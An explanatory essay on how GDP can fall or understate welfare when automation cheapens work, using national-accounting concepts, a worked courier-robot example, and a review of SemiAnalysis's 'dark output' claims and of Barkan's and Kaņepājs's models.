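# Measuring welfare gains from automation when GDP falls

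## What GDP counts and what it leaves out

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the standard measure of how much a country produces. Governments and newspapers often also treat it as a measure of how well the country is doing, but production and welfare don't always move together. If robots deliver the same parcels for less money, recorded output can fall even though everyone still gets their parcels. Rebuilding a town after a storm adds to output, although the storm has left the townspeople poorer. Distinguishing a real gap between GDP and welfare from a misunderstanding of how GDP works requires a few definitions from national accounting.

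The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, defines GDP in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) as the market value of the goods, services and structures an economy produces in a given period. GDP counts only final products, which are those bought for consumption, investment or export. Statisticians subtract intermediate purchases, which businesses use up in making their own products, to avoid counting them twice. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. If a household buys the same flour to bake at home, the flour is a final product and counts in full. An innovation can therefore affect measured GDP quite differently depending on whether it enters a single industry or reaches final buyers, as Hulten and Nakamura (2021) point out in *Expanded GDP for Welfare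 Measurement in the 21st Century*.

Money spent on final products becomes someone else's wages, profits or other income from production, so total output equals total income. Anyone who claims that a fall in GDP has left people better off must therefore explain what happened to the lost income.

### The production boundary

National accountants use a production boundary to separate the activities they count as production from those they leave out. They count nearly everything made for sale, but not housework, do-it-yourself projects or care of one's own family. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' glossary entry *production boundary* also excludes volunteer work and the natural growth of forests. The bureau says it omits housework because it has little effect on the rest of the economy and because including it would make the accounts less useful for purposes such as following the business cycle.

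GDP includes some things that have no market price. A family that owns its home pays no rent, so statisticians estimate the rent a tenant would pay and add it to GDP. Otherwise GDP would drop whenever a tenant bought the house. Government services such as policing also have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. Under that rule, a public office that automates its paperwork and does the same job at half the cost would contribute less to GDP at current prices.

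In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou considered measuring national income, which he called the "national dividend", by counting only what people sell for money. Under this rule he found what he called "violent paradoxes". When a man "marries his housekeeper or his cook, the national dividend is diminished", because she now cooks the same dinners without wages. Factory laws that sent women from paid work back to minding their children and mending clothes counted as a pure loss. Parliament raised the dividend by some £250,000 when it voted to pay its own members.

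Pigou still kept a definition close to this one, adding only the services of owner-occupied houses. He reasoned that any boundary narrower than the whole annual flow of goods and services would produce paradoxes, while including the whole flow would mean giving up money as the measure. He thought the compromise unsatisfactory but could find nothing better.

GDP also rises in the reverse of the housekeeper's case, when a family starts paying for work it used to do unpaid. In *GDP Doesn't Count Love*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) describes a grandmother who cooked every meal, sewed the clothes and raised the children without pay. His own family buys its meals and clothes and pays for help with the children. The children in both generations got food, clothing and care, but only the later arrangement enters GDP. Wolfers attributes much of what people call economic growth to this shift,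 which happened on a large scale as women moved into paid work in the second half of the twentieth century, and he sees it happening again with the care of the elderly. Paid jobs do produce something, so the growth is real, but it is overstated because nobody subtracts the housework that stopped.

### Nominal and real GDP

Nominal GDP adds up each year's output at that year's prices. It can rise because the country produced more or because prices rose. To separate the two, statisticians build a price index, also called a deflator, and divide nominal GDP by it. The result, real GDP, is meant to track quantities. If nominal GDP rises by 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2 percent.

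The difference between nominal and real income can be large. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, estimated that the income paid out to Americans fell 40 percent over the three years, the worst of the Great Depression. Consumer prices had fallen too, so the purchasing power of that income was down by perhaps 25 percent. He gave the second figure with some reluctance, because the best cost-of-living index he had covered only urban wage earners and took its weights from a survey fifteen years old. The accuracy of real income figures still depends on the price index used to calculate them.

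An economy makes millions of products, whose quantities change at different rates. Statisticians usually combine them by chain weighting. They compute real growth one year at a time, weighting each product's growth by its current share of spending, and then link the yearly rates into a series. In an economy that makes only haircuts, which stay at $10, and computers, which keep getting cheaper, they would weight the growth in each by its share of that year's spending.

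| Year | Haircuts | Computers | Price of a computer | Total spending | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | $100 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | $25 | $1,500 | 33% |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | $6.25 | $1,250 | 20% |

Nominal GDP falls by 25 percent in the second year and by 17 percent in the third, although nobody has fewer haircuts and everybody can have more computers. Real GDP grows by 50 percent in the second year, because the number of computers doubles and they start at half of spending. In the third year the number doubles again, but computers start at only a third of spending, so real GDP grows by 33 percent. (The American version of the method takes a geometric average of two calculations, one at the earlier year's prices and one at the later year's, and would give 34 and 22 percent.) If statisticians had kept the first year's prices throughout, they would have reported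 growth of 67 percent in the third year, because they would have valued computers that now sell for $6.25 at $100 each.

Two features of this example matter for automation. First, a product whose price falls faster than its sales rise takes up a shrinking share of total spending, so each further improvement in making it adds less to measured growth. Second, measured growth depends on whether statisticians record the fall in price. If they had recorded computer prices as unchanged, perhaps because each year's machine was a new model with no obvious predecessor, they would have reported a 25 percent drop in real output in the second year, even though the economy had expanded. Dynan and Sheiner, in *GDP as a measure of economic well-being*, judge that current price indexes work reasonably well for products that stay the same and less well for new or changing ones.

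### A year's production and accumulated wealth

GDP is a flow, measured per year or per quarter. Wealth is the stock of houses, machines, savings and other assets accumulated by a given date. A country can produce a lot in a year when its wealth shrinks. The Bureau of Economic Analysis excludes from income any change in wealth that does not come from current production, such as a rise in share prices or the loss of a house in a flood. Building a replacement house counts because it is current production.

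GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the capital worn out in producing it. Net domestic product does, so an economy with a GDP of $100 billion that wears out $15 billion of buildings and equipment in a year has a net domestic product of $85 billion. Pigou saw no real difference between the flour a bakery uses up in a day and the machinery it uses up over ten years, and thought a proper total should subtract both. This matters for automation because a firm that replaces long-lived machinery with equipment it must renew every three years can add to GDP through the renewals alone, without anyone consuming more.

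The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, the international rulebook for these statistics, keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition but gives net measures more weight. Singh (2025), in slides comparing the two editions, explains that net domestic product now also subtracts the depletion of natural resources, such as extracted oil. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, the group of international organisations that oversees the rulebook, recommended naming growth in the volume of net domestic product as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP. Even net domestic product does not record all lost wealth. Since 2009 the American accounts have treated catastrophe damage separately from ordinary wear, so their net domestic product, like GDP, does not subtract the damage from a hurricane.

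### Consumer surplus

Most buyers of a good would have paid more than its price. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, added up over all buyers. Imagine five people who would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for a ferry crossing. Those amounts form a small demand curve, and the surplus is the area under the curve and above the price. At a fare of $6, three people cross. They spend $18 on something worth $24 to them, which leaves a surplus of $6. At a fare of $2, all five cross, spending $10 and getting a surplus of $20. Spending on the ferry falls by almost half, while the surplus more than triples. At a fare of zero, spending would be zero and the surplus would be $30.

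Passengers gain $14 when the fare drops from $6 to $2, but whether society gains as much depends on why the fare dropped. If a new engine cut the cost of providing a crossing from $6 to $2, the whole $14 is a gain to society, provided the labour and fuel saved are used elsewhere. If a crossing always cost $2 to provide, the owner loses $12 of profit, and passengers and the owner together gain only $2. A large consumer surplus is therefore weak evidence of a social gain without information about the effects on sellers and their workers.

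Real GDP captures part of the change, since statisticians would see a lower fare and more crossings, but it does not include the surplus. A service that is free from its first day has no earlier price to compare, and Hulten and Nakamura point out that much of what people get from the internet is of this kind.

### Kuznets's warning

The best-known caution against reading welfare from national income comes from Kuznets, who led the work on a national income report that the US Senate requested in 1932. Senator Robert La Follette had urged the request. He wanted more federal spending against the Depression and, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis recounts in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), needed better data to decide where it should go. In the report, *National Income, 1929-32*, Kuznets (1934) included a section on "uses and abuses" of the figures and concluded that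 a nation's welfare "can, therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

Kuznets gave two reasons why a nation's welfare can scarcely be inferred from its national income. First, the total does not show how income is distributed among people, and nobody can judge economic welfare adequately without knowing that. Second, no income measure includes what he called the reverse side of income, the intensity and unpleasantness of the effort that goes into earning it. When machines take over hard or dull work, the relief to the worker is therefore a welfare gain that the total leaves out. Kuznets also objected to the common inference at the time that a 30 percent fall in national income, even at constant prices, meant a 30 percent fall in welfare. He had left housework out of his own estimates, partly because he lacked a reliable way to value it, and he noted that families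 were doing more for themselves as the market economy shrank.

A page before the warning, Kuznets wrote that income paid out per person, adjusted for prices, does shed light on changes in economic welfare. People who quote the warning tend to leave this out. Kuznets was warning against a careless inference, and he still thought the figures highly valuable to readers who kept their definition in mind.

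### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who write about automation and output often conflate three claims: that nominal GDP falls, that real GDP falls, and that real GDP grows more slowly than welfare.

A fall in nominal GDP may reflect only lower prices, as in the haircut and computer examples, though it can still hurt people whose debts are fixed in dollars. It is close to useless as a guide to welfare. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 rulebook, rejects changes in nominal terms even as an approximation of changes in well-being.

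A fall in real GDP is more serious because, if the price index is right, the country is producing less. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, finds only two such falls for the world as a whole between 1980 and 2025, in the financial crisis of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, and neither came from machines replacing labour. But people also lower real GDP when they choose shorter hours or start doing for themselves what they used to buy, and they may be better off for it. Even the 2020 fall is hard to interpret. Wolfers argues that people who stayed at home were doing immensely valuable unpaid work by keeping others from infection.

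Welfare can also grow faster than real GDP while both are rising. Hulten and Nakamura describe a free app that steers drivers around traffic jams, so that they arrive sooner and burn less petrol. The drivers are better off, but their lower spending on petrol reduces GDP unless they spend the savings on something else. Hulten and Nakamura call this output-saving innovation, a change that lets people reach the same welfare with fewer purchased goods. The textbook account treats welfare as a function of output alone, U(Q). They write it as U(c(Q,t)), where c is the way consumers turn purchases into things they value. Because c can improve over time, t, welfare can rise even when output, Q, does not. Their estimates suggest that GDP with such gains added has grown faster than ordinary real GDP over three decades. Dynan and Sheiner, however, find that changes in real GDP capture changes in economic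 well-being reasonably well, with the important exception of activity outside the market.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For instance, a study showing that welfare has grown faster than real GDP is not evidence that real GDP has fallen. Each of the following sections specifies which claim it is about.

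## How cheaper automated work can lower recorded output

A town of 1,000 households produces $50 million of goods and services a year, including 100,000 parcel deliveries at $8 each. The deliveries come to $800,000, or 1.6 percent of output. Fifteen couriers earn $600,000 of this, at $40,000 each, for a combined 30,000 hours of work. The other $200,000 pays for the delivery company's vans, depot and profit. The company then replaces the couriers with robots that cost about as much to run as the vans did, and competition pushes the price down to $2 per delivery. The same deliveries now cost $200,000, which saves the average household $600 a year.

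For simplicity, this example assumes that the town has no outside trade, other prices stay the same and households spend whatever money they save. The effect on GDP still depends on what the couriers do next, who buys the deliveries and how statisticians treat the price.

| After the robots arrive | Nominal GDP | Published real GDP | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers find other work worth $600,000 | No change | Up 1.2% | Households | Nobody, if the new jobs are as good |
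| Couriers stop working; statisticians record the price cut | Down 1.2% | No change | Households | Couriers, unless somebody compensates them |
| Couriers stop working; statisticians miss the price cut | Down 1.2% | Down 1.2% | Households | Couriers, unless somebody compensates them |
| Households own the robots; couriers stop working | Down 1.6%, before robot purchases and power | Down 1.6%, before robot purchases and power | Households | Couriers and the delivery company |
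| Shops pay for delivery and keep their prices; couriers stop working | No change | No change | Shop owners | Couriers |
| Shops pay for delivery and cut their prices; couriers stop working | Down 1.2% | No change | Shoppers | Couriers |

### What the couriers do next

Suppose the couriers become cooks and carers, and their new work sells for $600,000. Households pay for it with what they save on parcels, so nominal GDP stays at $50 million. At the old prices, however, the town's output rises to $50.6 million, because it still produces everything it did before, including all the deliveries, and now also produces the meals and care. Real GDP rises by 1.2 percent. Automation usually makes a country richer in this way, and real GDP measures the gain correctly. If the couriers can only find work worth $400,000, nominal GDP falls by 0.4 percent and real GDP rises by 0.8 percent. The town as a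 whole still gains, but the couriers lose $200,000 in wages.

If the couriers stop working altogether, nominal GDP falls by $600,000 to $49.4 million. The couriers lose that amount in wages, and their customers save the same amount on deliveries. The town produces exactly what it did before with 30,000 fewer hours of work, so real GDP is flat as long as statisticians record that the price of a delivery fell from $8 to $2.

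The hours the couriers no longer work are the town's only gain. The town could collect the $600 that each household saves and use it to pay the couriers their old wages. Everybody would then consume as much as before, and the couriers would have their time back. Real GDP is flat with or without this transfer, but without it each courier loses $40,000 a year while each household saves $600. A courier close to retirement may still welcome the free time, but one with a mortgage probably won't.

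### When statisticians miss the price cut

The price index will be wrong if statisticians treat robot delivery as a new product with no link to the old one. As Hulten and Nakamura explain, American price collectors often assume that the price of a wholly new product has moved like the average of its category, so the index omits the saving from switching to it. In the town, statisticians would see $200,000 of spending, assume a price of $8 and infer that households received 25,000 deliveries. Published real GDP would fall by 1.2 percent even though all 100,000 parcels arrived. Had the couriers found other work, the same mistake would have reduced published growth from 1.2 percent to zero.

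Leaving the price cut out of the price index doesn't affect parcel deliveries or wages, but it makes taxpayers pay more for pensions linked to prices. With a correct index, those pensions would fall by 1.2 percent, or rise by that much less in a year of general inflation.

The recorded loss cannot exceed what people used to spend on the service, which is 1.6 percent of output in this example, no matter how badly statisticians handle its price. For GDP to fall by a tenth in this way, services that make up at least a tenth of final spending would have to become almost free, with no new work taking their place.

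### When households own the robots

Now suppose each household buys its own robot and sends it to collect the parcels. Nobody sells deliveries any more, so they fall outside the production boundary and the whole $800,000 drops out of GDP. Even a perfect price index would not correct this, because there is no longer a sale to price. The couriers lose their wages and the delivery company loses its $200,000. Each household saves $800, less the cost of its robot.

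Household spending on the robots and their power offsets part of the fall in GDP. Under the rules in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *NIPA Handbook*, the manual for the US national accounts, a durable machine that a household buys counts as consumption in the year of purchase. Suppose each robot costs $600, lasts five years and uses $20 of power a year. In the first year households spend $620,000 on robots and power, and GDP is 0.4 percent below its old level. In each of the next four years they spend $20,000 and GDP is almost 1.6 percent below its old level, although the robots deliver as many parcels as in the first year.

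The fall in real GDP also depends on timing. If the delivery company had first cut its price to $2, and households had bought robots a year later, deliveries would have made up only 0.4 percent of spending when they left the accounts. Chain-weighted real GDP would then have fallen by 0.4 percent over the two years, although nominal GDP would still have fallen by 1.6 percent.

Coyle (2019) points out in *Do-it-yourself Digital* that GDP includes the money people spend on a service but not the time they put into it, so measured growth changes when they shift time between paid work and home. Statisticians do count the services of an owner-occupied house, yet Coyle sees no difference in principle between owning a house instead of renting and owning a washing machine instead of going to a launderette. She acknowledges that housing is a much bigger item and that the line between owning and renting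 is easier to draw.

She takes her framework from the economist Gary Becker, whose example was the barbershop. Safety razors and electric razors let men shave at home and skip the walk and the queue, so a shave became much cheaper to produce. Barbers switched to selling haircuts, and the recorded productivity of barbershops did not rise.

In Becker's model, a household makes things for itself out of purchased goods and its own time. If one unit takes an amount b of purchased goods at price p, and t hours that the household values at a wage w, its full price is pb + tw. Over five years, the town's robots and their power cost $1.40 a parcel. If sending a robot out takes three minutes of somebody's attention, at $20 an hour, that adds $1, and the full price is $2.40. This is far less than a courier's $8 but 40 cents more than the $2 that the robot company charges. That difference is enough to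 make hiring the company the better choice for households with access to it, which would keep deliveries inside the production boundary and therefore in GDP.

Coyle argues that people have been doing more work for themselves since the internet let them book their own travel and do their own banking. In Britain the share of people using online banking rose from 30 percent in 2007 to 63 percent in 2017, and the number of bank branches fell by 34 percent from 2003. Other things being equal, this lowers measured GDP compared with a world without the technology, although people spend what they save on something else, including their broadband bills. The banking figures don't measure how much output has left the national accounts, and Coyle notes that statistical agencies don't collect the data needed to do so.

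### When a shop pays for the delivery

Often the customer pays the shop and the shop pays for the delivery. Suppose the town's shops sell the goods in the 100,000 parcels for $40 a parcel, delivery included. The $8 the shop pays the courier is then an intermediate purchase, like the baker's flour, so each sale adds $40 to GDP, however the shop and the delivery company split it. Economists call each business's share, its sales minus its intermediate purchases, its value added.

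If the cost of delivery falls to $2 and the shops keep charging $40, neither nominal nor real GDP changes. The $600,000 that couriers used to earn becomes profit for the shops, and shoppers gain nothing. If competition makes the shops charge $34, nominal GDP falls by 1.2 percent and shoppers get the whole gain. Statisticians have a good chance of catching this price cut because they can compare the same kettle at $40 last year and $34 now.

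BEA puts the gross output of American industries in 2012 at $29.2 trillion and GDP at $16.3 trillion. The $12.9 trillion difference is intermediate purchases, the inputs that businesses buy from one another. Much of what businesses save through automation will therefore first change how industries divide value added among themselves. Those savings affect GDP only when businesses change what they sell to final buyers or the prices they charge them.

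### Output-saving innovation and expanded GDP

In all of these cases robots make the same deliveries with less labour. What Hulten and Nakamura call output-saving innovation instead lets people get the same benefit from fewer purchases. Suppose a free app groups each household's orders so that the same 100,000 parcels arrive in 75,000 deliveries, still made by courier at $8 each. Spending on deliveries falls by $200,000. If the couriers who lose hours find no other work, real GDP falls by 0.4 percent. This time statisticians have measured the fall correctly, because the town does produce fewer deliveries, even though households receive the same parcels.

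In their formula U[c(Q,t)], where Q is output and U is welfare, they call the function c a "consumption technology". They borrow the idea from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in 1966 that people want the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. One of his examples was a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social setting and can offer something neither offers alone. Delivery robots increase the Q that the town can produce with its workers, while the grouping app improves c, so a smaller Q gives the same U.

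A traffic app that saves petrol lowers GDP only when the driver is a household, because household petrol is a final purchase. When a delivery company uses the app, it spends less on petrol as an intermediate input. Its value added rises by the same amount, which offsets the fall in petrol sales, so GDP does not change.

To put a figure on such gains, Hulten and Nakamura ask how much people would be willing to pay for them. They add that amount, V, to GDP and call the sum expanded GDP. If an innovation makes everything people buy more useful by a proportion θ, then

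expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP, so V = θ × GDP and θ = V / GDP.

Nobody can observe θ, but researchers can estimate V from surveys or from people's behavior. The town's households would pay up to $200,000 a year for the grouping app because it saves them that much. GDP has fallen to $49.8 million, so θ is about 0.4 percent and expanded GDP is $50 million, the same as before the app. If the couriers find other work worth $200,000, GDP returns to $50 million and expanded GDP rises to $50.2 million.

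Hulten and Nakamura split θ into better information (μ) and better products at no extra cost (β). If output is measured at resource cost, the growth of welfare per person equals the growth of output per worker plus μ + β. Published real GDP growth already includes some of β because price collectors try to adjust for quality, so adding all of θ to it would count that part twice.

Adding up what people would pay for each product separately doesn't normally give what they would pay for all of them together, so estimates of V based on such sums can be wrong. A household might value both a search engine and a map app highly, but either might do much of the other's job. And if V covers ten years of improvements, it should not be counted in a single year's GDP.

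The theory explains slow growth better than it explains falling output. In the diagram that Hulten and Nakamura (2017) use to derive expanded GDP, welfare rises while output stays the same. For output to fall, people must also buy less, and the workers who made what they no longer buy must fail to produce something else. People don't always buy more of a product when it improves, since a patient with a more effective drug takes only the new dose, but they usually spend the money on something. Hulten and Nakamura proposed the theory in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* to help explain why growth in GDP per person dropped from 2.3 percent a year in 1995–2006 to 1.5 percent in 2010–2015, during a boom in information technology. They left open how much of the drop it could explain.

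### Dark output

*AI Dark Output*, a 2026 analysis by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes several of these effects under other names. SemiAnalysis uses "dark output" to mean economic value that AI makes possible but that official statistics miss or badly distort.

Substitution dark output is work that people used to do for pay and AI now does, such as drafting a simple legal document. New dark output is work that nobody used to pay for because it cost too much. When the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people start running one before every project. SemiAnalysis adds captured output, which is fully visible in GDP. The supplier has enough market power to keep charging the old price after AI takes over the work, so what was paid in wages becomes profit and GDP is unchanged. In the town, a robot company that still charged $8 would be producing captured output.

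SemiAnalysis also lists four ways in which the statistics can go wrong, and each has a counterpart in the town.

| SemiAnalysis's term | Meaning | In the town | Effect on recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shift | Work that people used to buy moves inside a household or a firm | Households buy their own robots | GDP falls for household buyers, and usually not for businesses |
| Price collapse | Statisticians read lower receipts as less work | They miss the cut from $8 to $2 | Real GDP falls although quantities do not |
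| Sector misrouting | The gain appears in a different industry from the one where AI creates it | An AI supplier's sales rise while the shops that use it look stagnant | Industry figures change, and the total need not |
| New work invisibility | The AI bill is the only record of the work | Households order extra parcels at $2 | GDP rises by less than the work is worth |

SemiAnalysis illustrates price collapse with a basic will. Its price fell from $400 to $150 over thirty years, less than 5 percent a year, and AI can now draft one for about 50 cents. Over roughly the same period, the official price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold. SemiAnalysis expects the recorded price to keep rising because lawyers will keep only the difficult documents. An index that followed the same document over time would avoid that error, but it would still miss wills that people draft at home. The international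 rules, as reproduced in CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, place "knowledge-capturing products" that households make for their own use outside the production boundary by convention.

According to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) in *Is Software Eating the World?*, the national accounts already record some income in the wrong sector. A company that rents AI through the cloud records an intermediate purchase, even when the system does the job of equipment the company might have owned. The income from the system then appears in the software industry instead of the company's own. Where cloud spending builds lasting capacity, GDP would also be higher if statisticians counted that spending as investment.

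New work cannot make GDP fall. Suppose that households order 50,000 extra parcels at $2 a delivery that they would not have ordered at $8. They spend another $100,000 on deliveries, but the extra parcels are worth between $2 and $8 each to them, or about $250,000 in total if the average is $5. The averaging formula in the American accounts would credit the town with about that amount if statisticians had recorded both prices. Otherwise, the receipts would understate the gain. An AI company's revenue is a particularly poor guide to how much work its systems do, because Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey found that the price of a given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, 2026).

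### The $10,000 HR service

In an example from SemiAnalysis, a firm pays an outside provider $10,000 for an HR service, such as payroll or recruitment, then does the same work in-house with $10 of AI. SemiAnalysis concludes that "GDP has declined by $9,990 despite the same work being done".

This is wrong for an ordinary business. Suppose the firm sells $100,000 of goods to households and pays no outside suppliers except the HR provider or the AI company, neither of which buys any inputs.

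| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales to households | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's payment for HR or AI | $10,000 | $10 |
| Firm's value added | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| HR provider's value added | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $10 |
| Total contribution to GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The firm keeps the $10,000 it used to pay the provider, less the $10 it now pays the AI company. Nominal GDP falls only if the firm passes the saving on to its customers, and then real GDP stays flat as long as statisticians record the lower prices. If the provider's staff find other paid work, GDP rises. Until they do, they may well be worse off, but GDP does not show this because their lost wages have become profit.

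Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, apply the same rule to free AI. They calculate what GDP would be if statisticians counted free chatbots, web search and other free content at the cost of providing it. Counting a chatbot leaves GDP unchanged when a salesperson uses it to translate a customer's question, because it is then an input to the firm's production. Counting a household's own use raises consumption and GDP. With household use included, real growth between 2022 and 2025 would have been 0.22 percentage points a year higher. Because they value the content at cost, their figure leaves out the consumer surplus that Hulten and Nakamura try to include.

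SemiAnalysis's arithmetic is correct for some buyers. A household that used to pay a lawyer $150 for a will and now drafts one with 50 cents of AI cuts its final purchases by $149.50. GDP falls by that amount unless the lawyer finds other work. A city council or a charity that saves $9,990 on HR also contributes $9,990 less to nominal GDP, because BEA values the output of governments and nonprofits at cost.

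The claim can even hold for a business if the purchase is an investment. BEA counts custom software as investment, so the $10,000 a firm pays for it counts directly in GDP. Software the firm writes for itself also counts, valued at either the market price of similar products or the cost of making it. If the firm instead writes the program in-house with $10 of AI and BEA values it at cost, investment and nominal GDP both fall by $9,990.

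### The $1.5 trillion estimate

SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could take over or substantially assist with tasks that cost roughly $1.5 trillion in labour. It describes this figure as "exposed labor, not missing output", so the figure does not measure the amount missing from GDP. The firm grades the evidence that AI can do each kind of task. The lowest standard is test results, and the two highest are a successful defence of the AI's work in court and, at the top, an insurer willing to cover the AI's mistakes. It counts tasks for which businesses say they already use AI in production, and has found none that meet the two highest standards. Most of its evidence so far is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

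Exposed labour cost would be a poor guide to lost output even if AI took over all of those tasks. The couriers' wages are $600,000 in every version of the town, but nominal GDP falls by between zero and $800,000 depending on the version, and real GDP may rise by 1.2 percent or fall by 1.6 percent. To estimate the change in output from the $1.5 trillion, SemiAnalysis would also have to know how much of the work went to final buyers, how far its price fell and what the people who used to do it are doing now.

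## Economic models in which automation lowers output or slows its growth

In the example of the delivery robots, the town's output fell only if the couriers stopped working, which the example assumed. An economic model has to explain why people would stop working, and how better machines could lower output when firms are free to keep using their old methods.

In the models of Casey Barkan and a few others, automation lowers output even when statisticians measure everything correctly. In Philip Trammell's models, output keeps rising, but its measured growth slows while welfare rises faster than before.

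### Workers who leave as wages fall

Nearly all economists who model automation assume that people work the same hours whatever the wage. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, dropped that assumption and found that better automation could reduce output. His first model had a single firm. He later showed that output can also fall when firms compete, and the competitive version is easier to follow.

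Firms in this economy make one product, so GDP is the quantity they make. Their old technology combines capital, such as machinery and computers, with labour. A new technology uses only capital and produces A units of output from each unit of it. The stock of capital, K, is fixed, and workers own none of it. Workers have a reservation wage, below which nobody works.

While A is low, firms ignore the new technology. Once A exceeds what a unit of capital earns in the old technology, owners start moving their capital across. They stop when the capital they have left behind also earns A. Workers now have less equipment to work with, so an extra hour of work produces less and the wage, w, falls. Competition leaves firms no profit beyond what they pay for capital and labour, L, so

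output = AK + wL.

As A rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. If hours stayed the same, output could not fall, because firms could keep producing the old way. But the lower wage leads some people to stop working, and each hour they withdraw reduces output by w. When this loss is larger than the gain from better machines, output falls. Once nobody works, output is AK, and every further improvement raises it.

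Output in Barkan's competitive model falls by about 40 percent with the simplest numbers, though he does not offer this as a forecast. In another version, people start out working half the hours they could, since he takes a 40-hour week to be roughly half the maximum. Output then falls by 8 percent, about twice the fall in American GDP in the 2008 recession.

### An example in which output falls and total welfare rises

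The following numbers fit Barkan's model but are not his. Suppose there is one unit of capital and the old technology produces √(capital × labour), so capital and labour each earn half of the output. At a wage of w, workers supply L = 10(w − 0.4) units of labour, so nobody works for 0.4 or less.

Before automation the wage is 0.5, workers supply one unit of labour and output is 1. Capital earns 0.5, so owners begin to use the new technology when A exceeds 0.5. From then on they keep L/(4A²) units of capital in the old technology, and the wage is 1/(4A).

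| A | Wage | Labour | Wage income | Capital income | Output | Cost of effort | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.550 | 0.798 | 0.233 | 0.565 |
| 0.600 | 0.417 | 0.17 | 0.069 | 0.600 | 0.669 | 0.068 | 0.601 |
| 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.625 |

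The cost of effort, which includes lost free time, is the least that workers would accept for the work they do. At the start, the most willing worker would accept 0.4 and the least willing needs the full 0.5, so the cost averages 0.45 per unit of labour.

As A rises from 0.5 to 0.625, output falls by 37.5 percent, but output minus the cost of effort rises from 0.55 to 0.625. People no longer give up any time to produce output, and the time they get back is worth more than the output they lose. Kuznets said national income leaves out this relief from work. Output does not return to its old level until A reaches 1, twice the value at which automation began.

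The total gain follows from an envelope argument, which also holds for other numbers. In a competitive market, the last hour anyone works adds w to output, and the worker values that hour of free time at w too. If the worker drops the hour, the lost output and the regained time cancel out. Owners are likewise indifferent about where they put the last unit of capital. So when A rises slightly, the shifts in labour and capital have no first-order effect on the total, and the gain comes from the extra output of capital already in the new technology. Adding up these small gains as A goes from 0.5 to 0.625 gives 0.075, which is the difference between 0.55 and 0.625.

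Workers' wages fall from 0.5 to zero, but they also avoid effort with a disutility of 0.45, so they are still worse off by 0.05. Capital income rises from 0.5 to 0.625, making the owners better off by 0.125. The owners could pay the workers 0.05 in compensation and still gain 0.075, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

Even the figure of 0.05 depends on the generous assumption that a worker who turns down a wage of 0.4 has something better to do and enough to live on. Barkan gives several reasons for a reservation wage: people may prefer to live on savings or welfare, the wage may be too low to keep them alive, or a legal minimum wage may stop firms from hiring them for less. A worker who would gladly have taken 0.3 but was legally barred from doing so loses more than the table shows. If people leave because the wage no longer buys enough food, the calculation makes no sense.

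The size of the fall also depends on how strongly labour responds to wages. In the example, a wage cut of 1 percent initially reduces labour by 5 percent. Most estimates of this response for the whole workforce are below 1 percent. If the response were half a percent at every wage, output in the same economy would fall by at most 2 percent and would return to its old level by the time A reached 0.7. Barkan's 8 percent comes from a version in which a 1 percent wage cut initially reduces labour by about 1 percent.

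The result also depends on the assumption that capital is fixed. Capital earns more after automation, so owners have a reason to build more of it, and 60 percent more capital would restore the lost output even with nobody working. Barkan defends the assumption for the case in which technology improves much faster than firms can add equipment. In that case, someone who expects to lose a job to a machine in, say, three years might work longer hours now to save.

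### When the people who decide keep only part of the output

Artūrs Kaņepājs argued in 2023, before either of Barkan's models, that owners can profit from automation that shrinks the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which employees receive 60 and the owners of firms 40. If the owners replace all employees with machines, they keep the whole output. They gain as long as the machines produce more than 40, so they would accept a fall in output from 100 to 41.

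Kaņepājs proposed a transfer as a remedy. If owners had to give 60 percent of the new output to their former employees, they would keep 40 percent, and automation would be profitable only if the machines produced more than 100.

Kaņepājs's argument needs two further assumptions. The former employees must have nothing else to produce, which is why he confines the argument to an economy with full automation. Their pay must also have stayed the same until they were replaced. Employees who expected to be replaced could offer to work for 55, which would leave the owners with 45 and no reason to automate and receive 41. In Barkan's competitive model, wages fall in this way, and output drops only because people then choose to work less.

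The firm in Barkan's 2024 model is more like Kaņepājs's owners. It is the only employer and the only seller, and it can raise its profit by cutting its wage bill by more than it cuts production. Better automation changes nothing for a long time, until A passes a threshold. Employment then quickly falls to zero and output falls by about 40 percent, more than the 30 percent fall in American GDP in the Great Depression. For some other parameter values, output does not fall.

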